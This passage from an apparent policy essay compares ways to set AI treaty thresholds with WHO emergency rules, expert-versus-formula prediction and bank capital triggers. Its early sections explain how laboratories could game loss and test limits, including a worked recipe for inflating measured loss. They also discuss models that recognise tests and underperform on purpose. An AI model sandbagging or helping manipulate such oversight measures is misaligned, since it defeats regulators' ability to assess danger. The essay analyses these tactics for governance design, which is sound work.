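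Laboratories could also keep discovering better training methods and save them until the limit rises. If a laboratory then broke the agreement, or a thief sold the methods to a rival, much of the delayed progress could arrive at once. Larsen and colleagues note that most ways of slowing AI have this problem, and that the time gained may be worth the risk.

### How to change the loss and keep the model

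Laboratories measure loss on different text and split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), David Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower and its models look closer to a fixed limit than they are.

A limit on loss per token can treat equally good models differently, because laboratories divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each have a total loss of 0.975 per word. A laboratory that uses 1.3 tokens per word reports a loss of 0.75 per token, while one that uses 1.95 reports 0.50. If the agency banned models with a loss below 0.70 per token, only the second would be illegal. The agency could fix this by measuring loss per character, and several people at OpenAI replied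 that the adjustment was easy. The problem can also arise within one company, since OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this change. OpenAI also admits that its set of private test code is small.

The length of each test passage also affects the loss, because the model has little context for predicting the first words. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) finds that the common method of cutting text into overlapping windows introduces biases that depend on length. The treaty would therefore have to specify the window size, or a laboratory could raise its loss by choosing a short one.

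Loss also depends on how confident a model is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse yes-or-no questions on which a model is always equally confident. If it answers a share a of them correctly and gives its chosen answer a probability of c, then

loss = −a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and 80 per cent confident has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85 per cent of the time but 99 per cent confident has a higher loss, 0.70, despite being more accurate, because confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Engineers can often correct overconfidence after training, so a laboratory might raise a model's measured loss by making it overconfident, without giving up much.

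Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. A model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text that contains one, though it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice an infinite loss, but a laboratory could raise the loss by a small amount instead. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68 and the rules require at least 0.70. The laboratory picks a symbol that makes up one token in 1,000 and trains the model to give it a probability of about one in ten trillion. This adds about 30 to the loss on that token and so about 0.03 to the average. The reported loss rises to 0.71, which meets the requirement.

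Kaplan thinks developers could evade the limit in such ways at almost no cost. Manheim considers pretraining loss harder to game than most other measures, unless a laboratory sabotages its result on a known dataset. Ordinary tests are even easier to fail on purpose, since a laboratory can train the model to give wrong answers. Compute is harder to fake in this way, because changing the model's answers can't make 10²⁵ operations look like 10²⁴.

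Models may also recognise a test without any help from the laboratory, and then behave differently or do worse than they could. Signs of this appeared in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but they concern behaviour, so they don't show how often models underperform on tests of skill. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of testing as loss falls. A low score then becomes weaker evidence that a dangerous skill is missing, though a high score is still good evidence that the model has it, because a model can't easily fake success. Loss is probably less vulnerable, because the tester reads the model's probabilities directly instead of asking it to perform a task.

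### What the remedies ask of the staff

The agency could keep its questions secret and replace them regularly. To measure loss, it could use text written after the model finished training, which the model can't have memorized. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. But staff would have to choose the text, and a dataset of English code might favor one company over another.

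Rotating the questions also lets staff change the effective limit, perhaps by accident. Under the formula above, a model that scores 60 per cent on one set of questions will score only 48 per cent on a set that is half a unit harder. If the limit is 55 per cent, switching to the harder set makes the model legal. An official who wanted to help a laboratory could choose harder questions and leave the number in the treaty unchanged.

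Statistical linking reduces this problem. Suppose an older model scores 73 per cent on the old questions and 27 per cent on the new ones. The new set must be two units harder on a logistic scale, so a model that scored 98 per cent on the old set should score about 88 per cent on the new one. The agency can keep the limit at a fixed level of ability and recalculate the passing score whenever it changes the questions. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a method of this kind. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an independent reference page, explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests. This helps when results are missing, but it also tempts a laboratory to submit only the tests on which its model did badly.

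The index still has a margin of error. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90 per cent interval from 142.6 to 147.3. If a treaty set the limit at 145, the model would be legal by its central score but illegal by the upper end of its interval. The interval is 4.7 points wide, which is about four months of progress at the frontier, where Epoch AI finds a gain of 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Drafters can choose in advance which figure counts. The cautious choice is the upper end, which would give laboratories a reason to narrow the interval by supplying more results.

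Someone also has to choose the tests and the models. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, most of these tests are internal and their links to the public tests are sparse, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Kaplan's comparison of o3 and GPT-4.5 therefore relies on an index that outsiders can't fully reproduce. The choice of models matters most if the agency wants to limit the speed of progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index with different groups of models, and the trend looked different each time. METR could share almost none of the underlying data.

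A single index can also hide a specific danger. If a model improves from 10 to 90 per cent on one test of virus design and nothing else changes, its average over 100 tests rises by less than one point. An agency would therefore probably want separate limits for the most dangerous skills, but it would then be relying again on individual tests, which become less useful over time.

In Faisal's account, Kaplan proposes combining a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also keep sharing loss data. Using several measures makes evasion harder, but the treaty has to say how to combine them. If crossing any one of four limits stops a model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless model, about 19 per cent of harmless models will be stopped. If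 a model is stopped only when it crosses all four, a laboratory can avoid the stop by manipulating one result. Staff could weigh the results case by case instead, but then the agency would no longer have a fixed trigger. Measuring research speed requires judgment in any case, as the disagreement between Anthropic and Mowshowitz over that threshold showed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a rule that seems to need less measurement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a laboratory would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Inspectors can count days more easily than they can test a model's skills, but someone first has to decide which models advance the frontier.

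Nearly all these remedies work better when outsiders have access inside the laboratory. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the second of five legislative principles in Amodei's latest essay covers testing and auditing, and the third calls for evaluators with "employee-like access". Such access matters because the most capable models may not be public. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Kaplan's post includes an internal Anthropic model with an index score of 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A trigger that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the internal one.

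Evaluators with this access could read the training code, check the data and briefly train the model further to bring out skills a laboratory had hidden. They would also have to decide what counts as manipulation. Larsen and colleagues describe a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. This might raise the loss on the official test, but the company might have adopted the method simply because it works better. The evaluators would have to judge the company's reasons, or estimate what the loss would have been under the old method.

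The treaty would need to specify what happens if auditors find manipulation. If the agency can only ask for a new test, the laboratory gains time and may try something subtler. If the finding counts as crossing the limit, the auditors can stop a model whose official score is within the limit, and the laboratory will want a way to challenge them.

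## New diseases and the International Health Regulations

A test of hacking skill can't detect other dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Health officials face the same difficulty with new diseases. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report certain outbreaks. Governments first relied on a list of diseases and later added a short set of questions for cases the list did not cover. They also gave WHO's Director-General the power to declare an emergency, and new diseases have since tested all three methods.

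### Three listed diseases

Under the 1969 regulations, as amended in 1981 to remove smallpox after its eradication, countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A laboratory could confirm whether a country had a case of cholera, so nobody at WHO had to judge how bad the outbreak was.

Governments sometimes hid listed diseases despite their duty to report them, because a report could be expensive. When plague broke out in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods. By one widely cited estimate, India lost about $1.7 billion. India knew exactly what it had to report, but that did not restrain its trading partners.

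The list's greater weakness was that it left out new diseases. In November 2002 people in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with an unusual pneumonia, later named SARS. The cause was a coronavirus that scientists had never seen. The regulations didn't require China to report the disease, because it wasn't cholera, plague or yellow fever. Provincial investigators had described the illness by late January 2003, but China gave WHO no official account until 11 February, when it reported about 300 cases and five deaths. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. About 8,100 people caught SARS, and 774 died.

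A longer list would not have solved the problem, since nobody can list a virus before discovering it. Listing "unexplained pneumonia" would have led to constant reports, because hospitals see cases of it all the time.

In March 2003 Gro Harlem Brundtland, then WHO's Director-General, issued a global alert about SARS, and WHO later advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Guangdong and Toronto. The regulations gave her no explicit power to do so. The warnings probably helped contain SARS, but Canada objected strongly to the one about Toronto, and WHO withdrew it within a week. Staff judgment let WHO respond to a disease that was not on the regulations' list, but a government that objected had no agreed criteria to appeal to.

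### Four questions in Annex 2

WHO's members adopted new regulations in 2005, which took effect in 2007. *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007) explains that countries now had to report any event that might become an international emergency, and needed an algorithm to identify such events. The drafters put one in Annex 2.

The annex still lists four diseases for which a country must report even a single case: smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, and human influenza of a new subtype. The diseases that used to require a report automatically are now on a second list, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. Officials must always assess cases of these diseases but need not always report them.

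For everything outside the first list, including illnesses of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

The country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, countries have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it.

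If these rules had been in force in late January 2003, China would have had to report the outbreak in Guangdong within days, even though the disease had no name. An official there would have known of a severe pneumonia that infected hospital staff and had no known cause, so the answers to the first two questions would both have been yes. The official would not have needed to answer the other two, although Guangdong's border with Hong Kong made international spread likely.

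An AI agency could use similar questions. If the imaginary laboratory had to report any capability that was both serious and unexpected, it would have to notify the agency of its model's hacking skill in the fourth week, no matter how far the run was below the compute threshold.

### Ten invented outbreaks

Answering the four questions requires judgment, and WHO funded a study of whether officials in different countries would answer them alike. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011, *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*) sent ten short descriptions of invented events to the offices that handle these reports in 193 countries, and 142 replied. The events included a pneumonia that killed health workers, drinking water contaminated with arsenic, a case of polio, a rise in dengue fever and injuries from an accidental explosion. Officials answered the four questions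 for each event and judged whether the regulations required a report. Seven international experts did the same, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them gave it.

The experts considered five of the ten events reportable, and the typical country identified four of them. They considered another four not reportable, and the typical country got only two of these right. The experts disagreed about the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, though 78 per cent of the countries would have reported it.

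Officials mostly agreed when common sense was enough. Almost all of them thought that arsenic in the water was serious and that burns from an explosion could not spread abroad. They disagreed over words such as "significant" and "unexpected". Some considered bacteria that resisted every available antibiotic unexpected, while others did not, perhaps because resistance has been growing for years. Most thought the event serious, so the decision to report it depended largely on whether they considered it unexpected. An AI agency would have the same argument about a model that was much better at hacking than the last one, because new models usually improve that much.

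Nearly two-thirds of officials also broke the rule that two yes answers require a report at least once, and this happened in 15 per cent of all assessments. On the events where the rule applied, officials found at least two criteria satisfied 71 per cent of the time but judged only 66 per cent of the events reportable. If they had followed the rule strictly, the typical country would have correctly dismissed only one of the four harmless events instead of two, and would not have caught significantly more of the reportable ones. Breaking the rule therefore brought officials closer to the experts. But the experts never broke it. They reached different results because they answered the four questions differently, so better guidance on what the words in those questions mean might have helped as much as more freedom to depart from the rule.

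*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern. Annex 2 identified 95.6 per cent of the events that should be reported to WHO but correctly excluded only 38 per cent of the rest, and 35.5 per cent of the resulting reports were justified. These figures imply that about 26 of every 100 events needed a report, and that officials would report 25 of them along with 46 that WHO did not need.

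Both groups of researchers thought this acceptable while WHO receives few reports. It would be much less acceptable if each report stopped something. Suppose an AI agency applied a questionnaire as accurate as the typical country in Haustein and colleagues' study to the earlier example of 400 training runs, 8 of them dangerous. The questionnaire would flag, on average, 6.4 dangerous runs and 196 safe ones. The staff could read about 200 reports a year, but an agency that halted 196 safe runs would soon lose its members. Questions like these are useful for deciding what experts should look at.

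### The notice from Wuhan

A paper exercise shows what officials think they should report, but they may act differently when a report would embarrass their government. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information", and they suspected that the cause was weak surveillance and domestic politics rather than the four questions.

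The start of COVID-19 fits that explanation. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China noticed a statement about cases of viral pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. There were 27 known patients, seven of them severely ill, and nobody had identified the cause. A serious illness of unknown origin meets two of the criteria, yet WHO learned of the outbreak from a public web page. WHO asked for details the next day and received them on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours.

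WHO could make that request because the 2005 regulations let it use unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. Under the older rules, it had depended on governments to notify it. An AI agency that relied on laboratories to report surprises would need a similar power to follow up on leaks, whistleblower reports and published results.

### Who declares an emergency

After an event is reported to WHO, the Director-General decides whether it is a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm under the regulations. The paper *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* gives the definition as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The definition specifies no number of cases, deaths or countries.

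Before deciding whether to declare an emergency, the Director-General consults the country where the outbreak is happening and then gets advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the first use of this procedure, on 25 April 2009, when the committee met and the Director-General declared an emergency over a new influenza virus the same day. The committee met by telephone within 48 hours of the decision to call the meeting, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

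The head of WHO's secretariat decides whether an event is an emergency and declares it one. The committee can only advise, and member states do not vote. IAEA staff, by contrast, must leave such decisions to the Board. The table shows how WHO's process has varied since 2018.

| Date | Outbreak | Committee's advice | Director-General's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018, April and June 2019 | Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Against, three times | No declaration |
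| July 2019 | The same outbreak | In favor | Emergency |
| 22–23 January 2020 | COVID-19 | Divided | No declaration |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | In favor | Emergency |
| June 2022 | Mpox | Against, with some dissent | No declaration |
| July 2022 | Mpox | Divided, with a majority against | Emergency |
| May 2026 | Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | Had not met | Emergency |

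Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, an Ethiopian former health minister, was Director-General throughout.

### Waiting over Ebola

The Congolese government announced the Ebola outbreak on 1 August 2018. By June 2019, more than 1,400 people had died and infected travellers had crossed into Uganda. The committee agreed that the event was extraordinary and might spread internationally, but advised against a declaration because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response. Preben Aavitsland, who chaired the June meeting and had been one of the seven experts in Haustein and colleagues' study, said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose.

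The committee feared that other countries would close their borders, which would hurt the local economy and make it harder to bring in staff and supplies. India's experience in 1994 had shown that this fear was reasonable. But the regulations define an emergency by the event itself, not by whether announcing it would do good. The committee had combined a finding about the outbreak with a decision about the best response, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it thought the danger was small or that announcing an emergency would do harm.

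In July a case appeared in Goma, a city of around two million people on the border with Rwanda. The committee changed its advice and Tedros declared an emergency, nearly a year into the outbreak. The delay may not have caused many deaths, since WHO and others had been working in the area from the start and were using an effective vaccine. But it weakened emergency declarations as a signal, because governments could see that more than a thousand deaths had not been enough to prompt one.

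### A divided committee on COVID-19

*WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020) reports that the committee had 15 members. Jee, a South Korean scientist who served on it, saw declaring an emergency partly as a way to alert countries with weak health systems to prepare. On 22 and 23 January the members split almost evenly on whether to declare one. China had reported fewer than 600 cases, and only a few had appeared abroad. Several members thought it was too early to act when the only choice was to declare an emergency or not, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level.

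Tedros did not declare an emergency. By the time the committee met again on 30 January, China had reported more than 7,700 cases and 18 other countries had also found cases. This time the members advised him to declare an emergency, and he did so that day.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It was at least as critical of what governments did next, because many waited to see what would happen. It called February 2020 a lost month. If the panel is right, the committee's week of hesitation did less damage than the weeks in which governments paid little attention to the emergency. Even a perfect judgment of the evidence on 22 January might not have led most countries to act.

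### Overruling the committee on mpox

Mpox, a relative of smallpox, had long circulated in parts of Africa, but in May 2022 it began to spread between people in Europe and the Americas. In June most of the committee advised against declaring an emergency, and Tedros followed the advice. By late July WHO knew of more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. Tedros said that nine members were still opposed and six were in favor. On 23 July he declared an emergency anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

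The opponents had serious reasons. The disease had killed very few people in the new outbreak, and some members worried that an alarm would stigmatise men who had sex with men, who were most of the patients. Tedros pointed to the disease's rapid spread by routes that scientists did not yet understand well, and concluded that the outbreak met the definition.

New cases began to fall within weeks, and the Director-General ended the emergency in May 2023. This does not settle who was right, because vaccination and changes in behaviour probably both helped, and nobody can say how much the declaration contributed to either. The episode shows one benefit of giving a named official the final decision, since a committee that needed a majority would not have declared an emergency. The same arrangement would also let a Director-General ignore nine well-founded objections.

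Nigeria had been dealing with an unusual mpox outbreak since 2017, but WHO called a committee over the disease only after it had reached wealthy countries. Experts with wide discretion can miss a danger because they are paying attention to something else, and the secretariat of an AI agency could overlook a small laboratory in a country its staff rarely visit.

### Studies of the committees' reasoning

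Mullen and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read 66 statements from committees on nine outbreaks. They recorded which of the definition's three criteria each committee relied on and how it explained its advice. The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and many did not specify which criteria an outbreak had met. Mullen and colleagues wanted standard guidance on what the criteria mean and a clear justification for each criterion.

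Polio and MERS show some of the inconsistency. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it eleven years later, although the regulations define an emergency as an "extraordinary" event. It never declared one over MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it and that caused 186 cases in South Korea in 2015 after one traveller brought it home. Both decisions can be defended. MERS rarely spread far outside hospitals. Polio was close to being eradicated and countries did not want to lose that progress, but that reason has little to do with the definition.

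The study relied on public statements, so it could not show whether committees reasoned badly or just explained their reasoning badly. A committee might discuss every criterion carefully and then publish two vague paragraphs. The difference would hardly matter to an AI laboratory trying to work out where the threshold is.

Eccleston-Turner and Wenham argue in *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2021) that politics and factors outside the legal criteria have influenced these decisions. Such factors would be hard to exclude completely, because a Director-General who ignores the likelihood of border closures may cause harm that the definition does not mention. The regulations could address this by separating the question of whether an emergency exists from the question of what countries should do about it, and considering likely side effects only in the second.

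### A higher alarm

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, in their first major revision since 2005. The main addition to the alarm system is the "pandemic emergency". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the text. An outbreak qualifies only if it is already an international emergency, comes from a communicable disease and meets four more conditions:

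- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving whole governments and societies.

A country must report an event that meets two of the four criteria in Annex 2, but a pandemic emergency must meet all four conditions in its own definition. Those conditions contain no numbers. Terms such as "high risk" and "substantial" leave as much to judgment as the old definition did, and the Director-General still decides whether an event qualifies.

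The committee of January 2020 wanted a level below the existing alarm, so that WHO could issue a formal warning while the experts were still unsure. The members instead put the new level above it, to address a different problem, that governments did too little after the first alarm. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal force under the regulations, but many governments reacted more strongly to it than to the declaration six weeks earlier.

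The new pandemic emergency level changes little about the response, because the amended articles on emergency assistance, medical supplies and temporary recommendations also apply to an ordinary international emergency. A finance minister may still be more willing to release money once a pandemic emergency is declared. But if an AI treaty had a second threshold with the same consequences as the first, laboratories would have little reason to care about crossing it.

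Some smaller changes affect how much freedom officials have. A country that lacks the information to complete Annex 2 "should" now keep WHO informed, where the old text said "may". The same change of wording applies to WHO sharing what it knows with other countries when a country refuses its offer of help with a serious risk. WHO's resolution *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* contains these changes and a request that the Director-General develop a method of risk assessment for declaring emergencies and review it regularly with member states. That could address part of Mullen and colleagues' criticism without adding a number to the definition.

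The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 in most member states. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, stressed that the amendments give WHO no new powers. The United States had rejected them in July, as ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025) reports, and said they expanded WHO's role in emergencies. Israel and Italy also announced their rejection. The amendments add tasks for WHO, such as helping countries get medical supplies, but don't let it give governments orders.

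Such amendments bind any country that does not reject them before the deadline, and a country that rejects them keeps the old rules without stopping the others from adopting the new ones. This makes the regulations far easier to update than MIRI's draft treaty, where a single member can block a change. The arrangement suits disease reporting because a country that follows slightly older rules is still useful to its neighbours. It would suit an AI compute limit much less well, because if better algorithms made a lower limit necessary and one major AI power kept the old one, the other powers would have a strong reason to keep it too.

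### Ebola in 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Congolese government announced that laboratories had confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a cause of Ebola disease, in eight samples. Uganda confirmed a case the same day. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), dated 17 May, declared an international emergency before any committee had met.

In its statement, WHO addressed each of the three parts of the definition. It considered the outbreak extraordinary partly because its full extent was unknown. Health workers had found 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested many more infections than anyone had counted. The disease had already spread internationally, since two patients with no apparent link to each other had travelled to Kampala. Countries needed to coordinate to establish the outbreak's extent and control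 it. WHO also ruled out a pandemic emergency, but gave no separate reasons for doing so.

WHO first counted a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, as part of the evidence, then corrected its statement the same day after another test came back negative. The conclusion did not depend on that case, but a rule that required confirmed cases in three cities, for example, could have triggered an alarm and cancelled it the same day.

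A committee met before each of the eight emergency declarations between 2009 and 2024, but the regulations also allow a declaration before the committee meets. If the Director-General and the affected countries agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General needs the committee's views only on what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee has to consider the declaration itself. In 2026 the committee met two days after the declaration and supported it, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). A full set of recommendations followed on 22 May.

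WHO declared the emergency two days after laboratory confirmation, compared with almost a year in the outbreak that began in 2018. Even so, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths. That is more than three times as many cases as in the earlier outbreak. Kenya and Nigeria had also found cases. On 18 November, Tedros followed the committee's advice and kept the emergency in force.

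The comparison does not show that early declarations are useless. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus, and armed violence kept health workers out of some areas. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 died outside treatment centres. The outbreak was also well under way when the laboratories identified it. WHO warned that GeneXpert, a widely used automated testing system, cannot detect this virus. A clinic relying on it could have tested an infected patient, got a negative result and wrongly ruled out Ebola. Similarly, an AI evaluation designed around known dangers could miss a new one and give false reassurance.

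### Recommendations, not orders

When the Director-General declares an emergency, WHO shares information and issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless it renews them. It cannot close an airport, quarantine a city or fine a government. In May 2026 WHO urged other countries not to close their borders or restrict trade, and asked them to report any travel measures they took. It had also advised against travel restrictions on 30 January 2020. The United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and dozens of other countries soon imposed their own restrictions.

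Governments can therefore tolerate a Director-General with wide discretion, because they are free to ignore WHO's recommendations. They would probably want much tighter control over an official who could stop a training run on which a company had spent a billion dollars. The company would also contest any unclear wording in the criteria, whereas few governments bother to dispute the details of recommendations they can ignore.

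Automatic consequences might also make the experts more cautious. The committee hesitated over Ebola in 2019 because it feared what governments might do after a declaration alone. If a finding of danger automatically halted a laboratory's work, experts who were 60 per cent sure might keep quiet until they were 90 per cent sure. An AI agency could reduce the pressure to wait by attaching a mild consequence to an early finding, such as daily reports from the laboratory or a ban on copying the model to other sites. This would be the intermediate level that the COVID-19 committee wanted.

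For more dangerous cases, the agency could copy the timing of the 2026 declaration. The Director-General would order a short pause immediately, outside experts would review it within days, and it would expire on a fixed date unless someone with authority renewed it. But in 2026 the Congolese and Ugandan governments cooperated openly with WHO, and both wanted help. A government whose leading laboratory had just been ordered to stop would have much less reason to agree within 48 hours.

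## Whether formulas or experts decide more accurately

WHO's committees applied one definition inconsistently, but a formula might not have produced better decisions. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl gathered about 20 studies in which trained professionals and a statistical formula predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. The formula did about as well as the professionals, or better, in all but one study.

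### 136 comparisons

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour that compared experts, who combined the evidence in their heads, with mechanical procedures, such as equations, that combined it by a fixed method. The mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were roughly level. Experience didn't close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews.

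Grove and Meehl attribute the few cases in which experts did better to chance and to the experts having more information than the formula (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). A later review of 67 studies of mental health predictions also found statistical methods more accurate, by 13 per cent in the most rigorous comparisons.

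In many comparisons, formulas and experts were equally accurate. A hospital can then use the formula to save its doctors' time, but an AI agency that judges perhaps 30 frontier models a year has few enough cases for experts to judge each one.

Formulas do well mainly because they are consistent. The same inputs always produce the same answer, whereas two experts may weigh the same facts differently, and one expert may weigh them differently on Monday and Friday. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error:

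average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter around it. Suppose staff rate a model's danger from 0 to 10 and the correct rating is 6. Experts who are right on average but have a scatter of 2 points have an average squared error of 4. A formula that always gives 5 has a squared error of only 1. If the agency pauses any model rated 5 or higher, the formula will pause this one every time, but a single expert will let it through about three times in ten.

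Averaging the judgments of four experts would halve the scatter and make their error about the same as the formula's. This works only if their mistakes are independent, and experts from the same small professional circle may all make the same mistake.

The American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that a formula can beat expert judgment without being finely tuned. He said it can be enough to choose sensible factors, know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, and add them up with equal weights.

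### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which people should overrule the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation takes no account of broken legs because none occurred among the 750 cases in the sociologist's data. The half-trained model's unexpected skill at hacking is a similar reason to overrule a compute threshold, which takes no account of that skill.

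But experts also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 per cent of ordinary cases and the wrong one whenever there is a broken leg. If two cases in 100 involve broken legs and the experts spot both, they gain two correct decisions. Each time they mistake an ordinary case for a broken leg and reverse the formula's answer, they lose 0.8 correct decisions on average, so they are still ahead after two such mistakes but behind after three. *Noisy Experts?*, a study of bank examiners by Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), cites research in which hiring managers overruled an algorithm even when they had no better information.

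That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as pausing a safe one, experts who add a pause need to be right only about 2 per cent of the time to do more good than harm, while those who lift a pause need to be right about 98 per cent of the time. A treaty could therefore reasonably let staff overrule a formula more easily to add a pause than to lift one.

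### When a bank runs short of capital

American bank regulators have tried both fixed triggers and staff judgment, with billions of dollars at stake. Until 1991 they had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with troubled banks. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the congressional auditor now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision did not raise the bank's capital or correct the causes of the problem.

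Congress responded that year with a system called prompt corrective action. A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. Under the rules in force during the financial crisis, a bank whose capital fell below 4 per cent of its assets had to submit a plan to rebuild that capital. Regulators had to take stricter action as capital fell further, and at 2 per cent they generally had to close the bank within 90 days. Other triggers took into account how risky the assets were.

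Few banks failed before 2007, so the financial crisis was the first serious test of fixed capital triggers. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell below the required capital levels between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still short of capital or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved or merged, with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
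| Open, adequately capitalised and off the problem list | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without first crossing a trigger. The triggers predicted failure well, since they caught 92 per cent of the failures and few of the banks they caught had recovered. But they gave warning too late. All 270 banks that failed after crossing a trigger cost the deposit insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for banks that had crossed no trigger. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

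Capital falls late because a bank can have bad loans for months before it records the losses. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and owes $950 million, so its capital is 5 per cent. Borrowers will never repay $32 million of its loans, but its accounts still count them at full value. When the bank writes them off, its capital drops to $18 million, or 1.9 per cent of its remaining assets, which takes it from healthy to near closure in one step. In GAO's data, 40 per cent of the failed banks that crossed a trigger had already fallen past the first level when they entered the process.

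Regulators told GAO that the system was not designed for such a sudden downturn. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that regulators had applied the triggers appropriately but that relying on capital had inherent limits. The triggers also had benefits that don't appear in a count of bank failures. Banks held extra capital to avoid setting them off, and state regulators under pressure to keep a bank open could point to a rule that required them to close it.

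### Early warnings, late action

The examiners often recognised trouble much sooner. Among 252 failed banks, regulators had put 82.5 per cent on a watch list in the two years before failure, and the median gap between listing and failure was 631 days. But they often did little about it. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Later in the crisis, that share fell to about 22 per cent.

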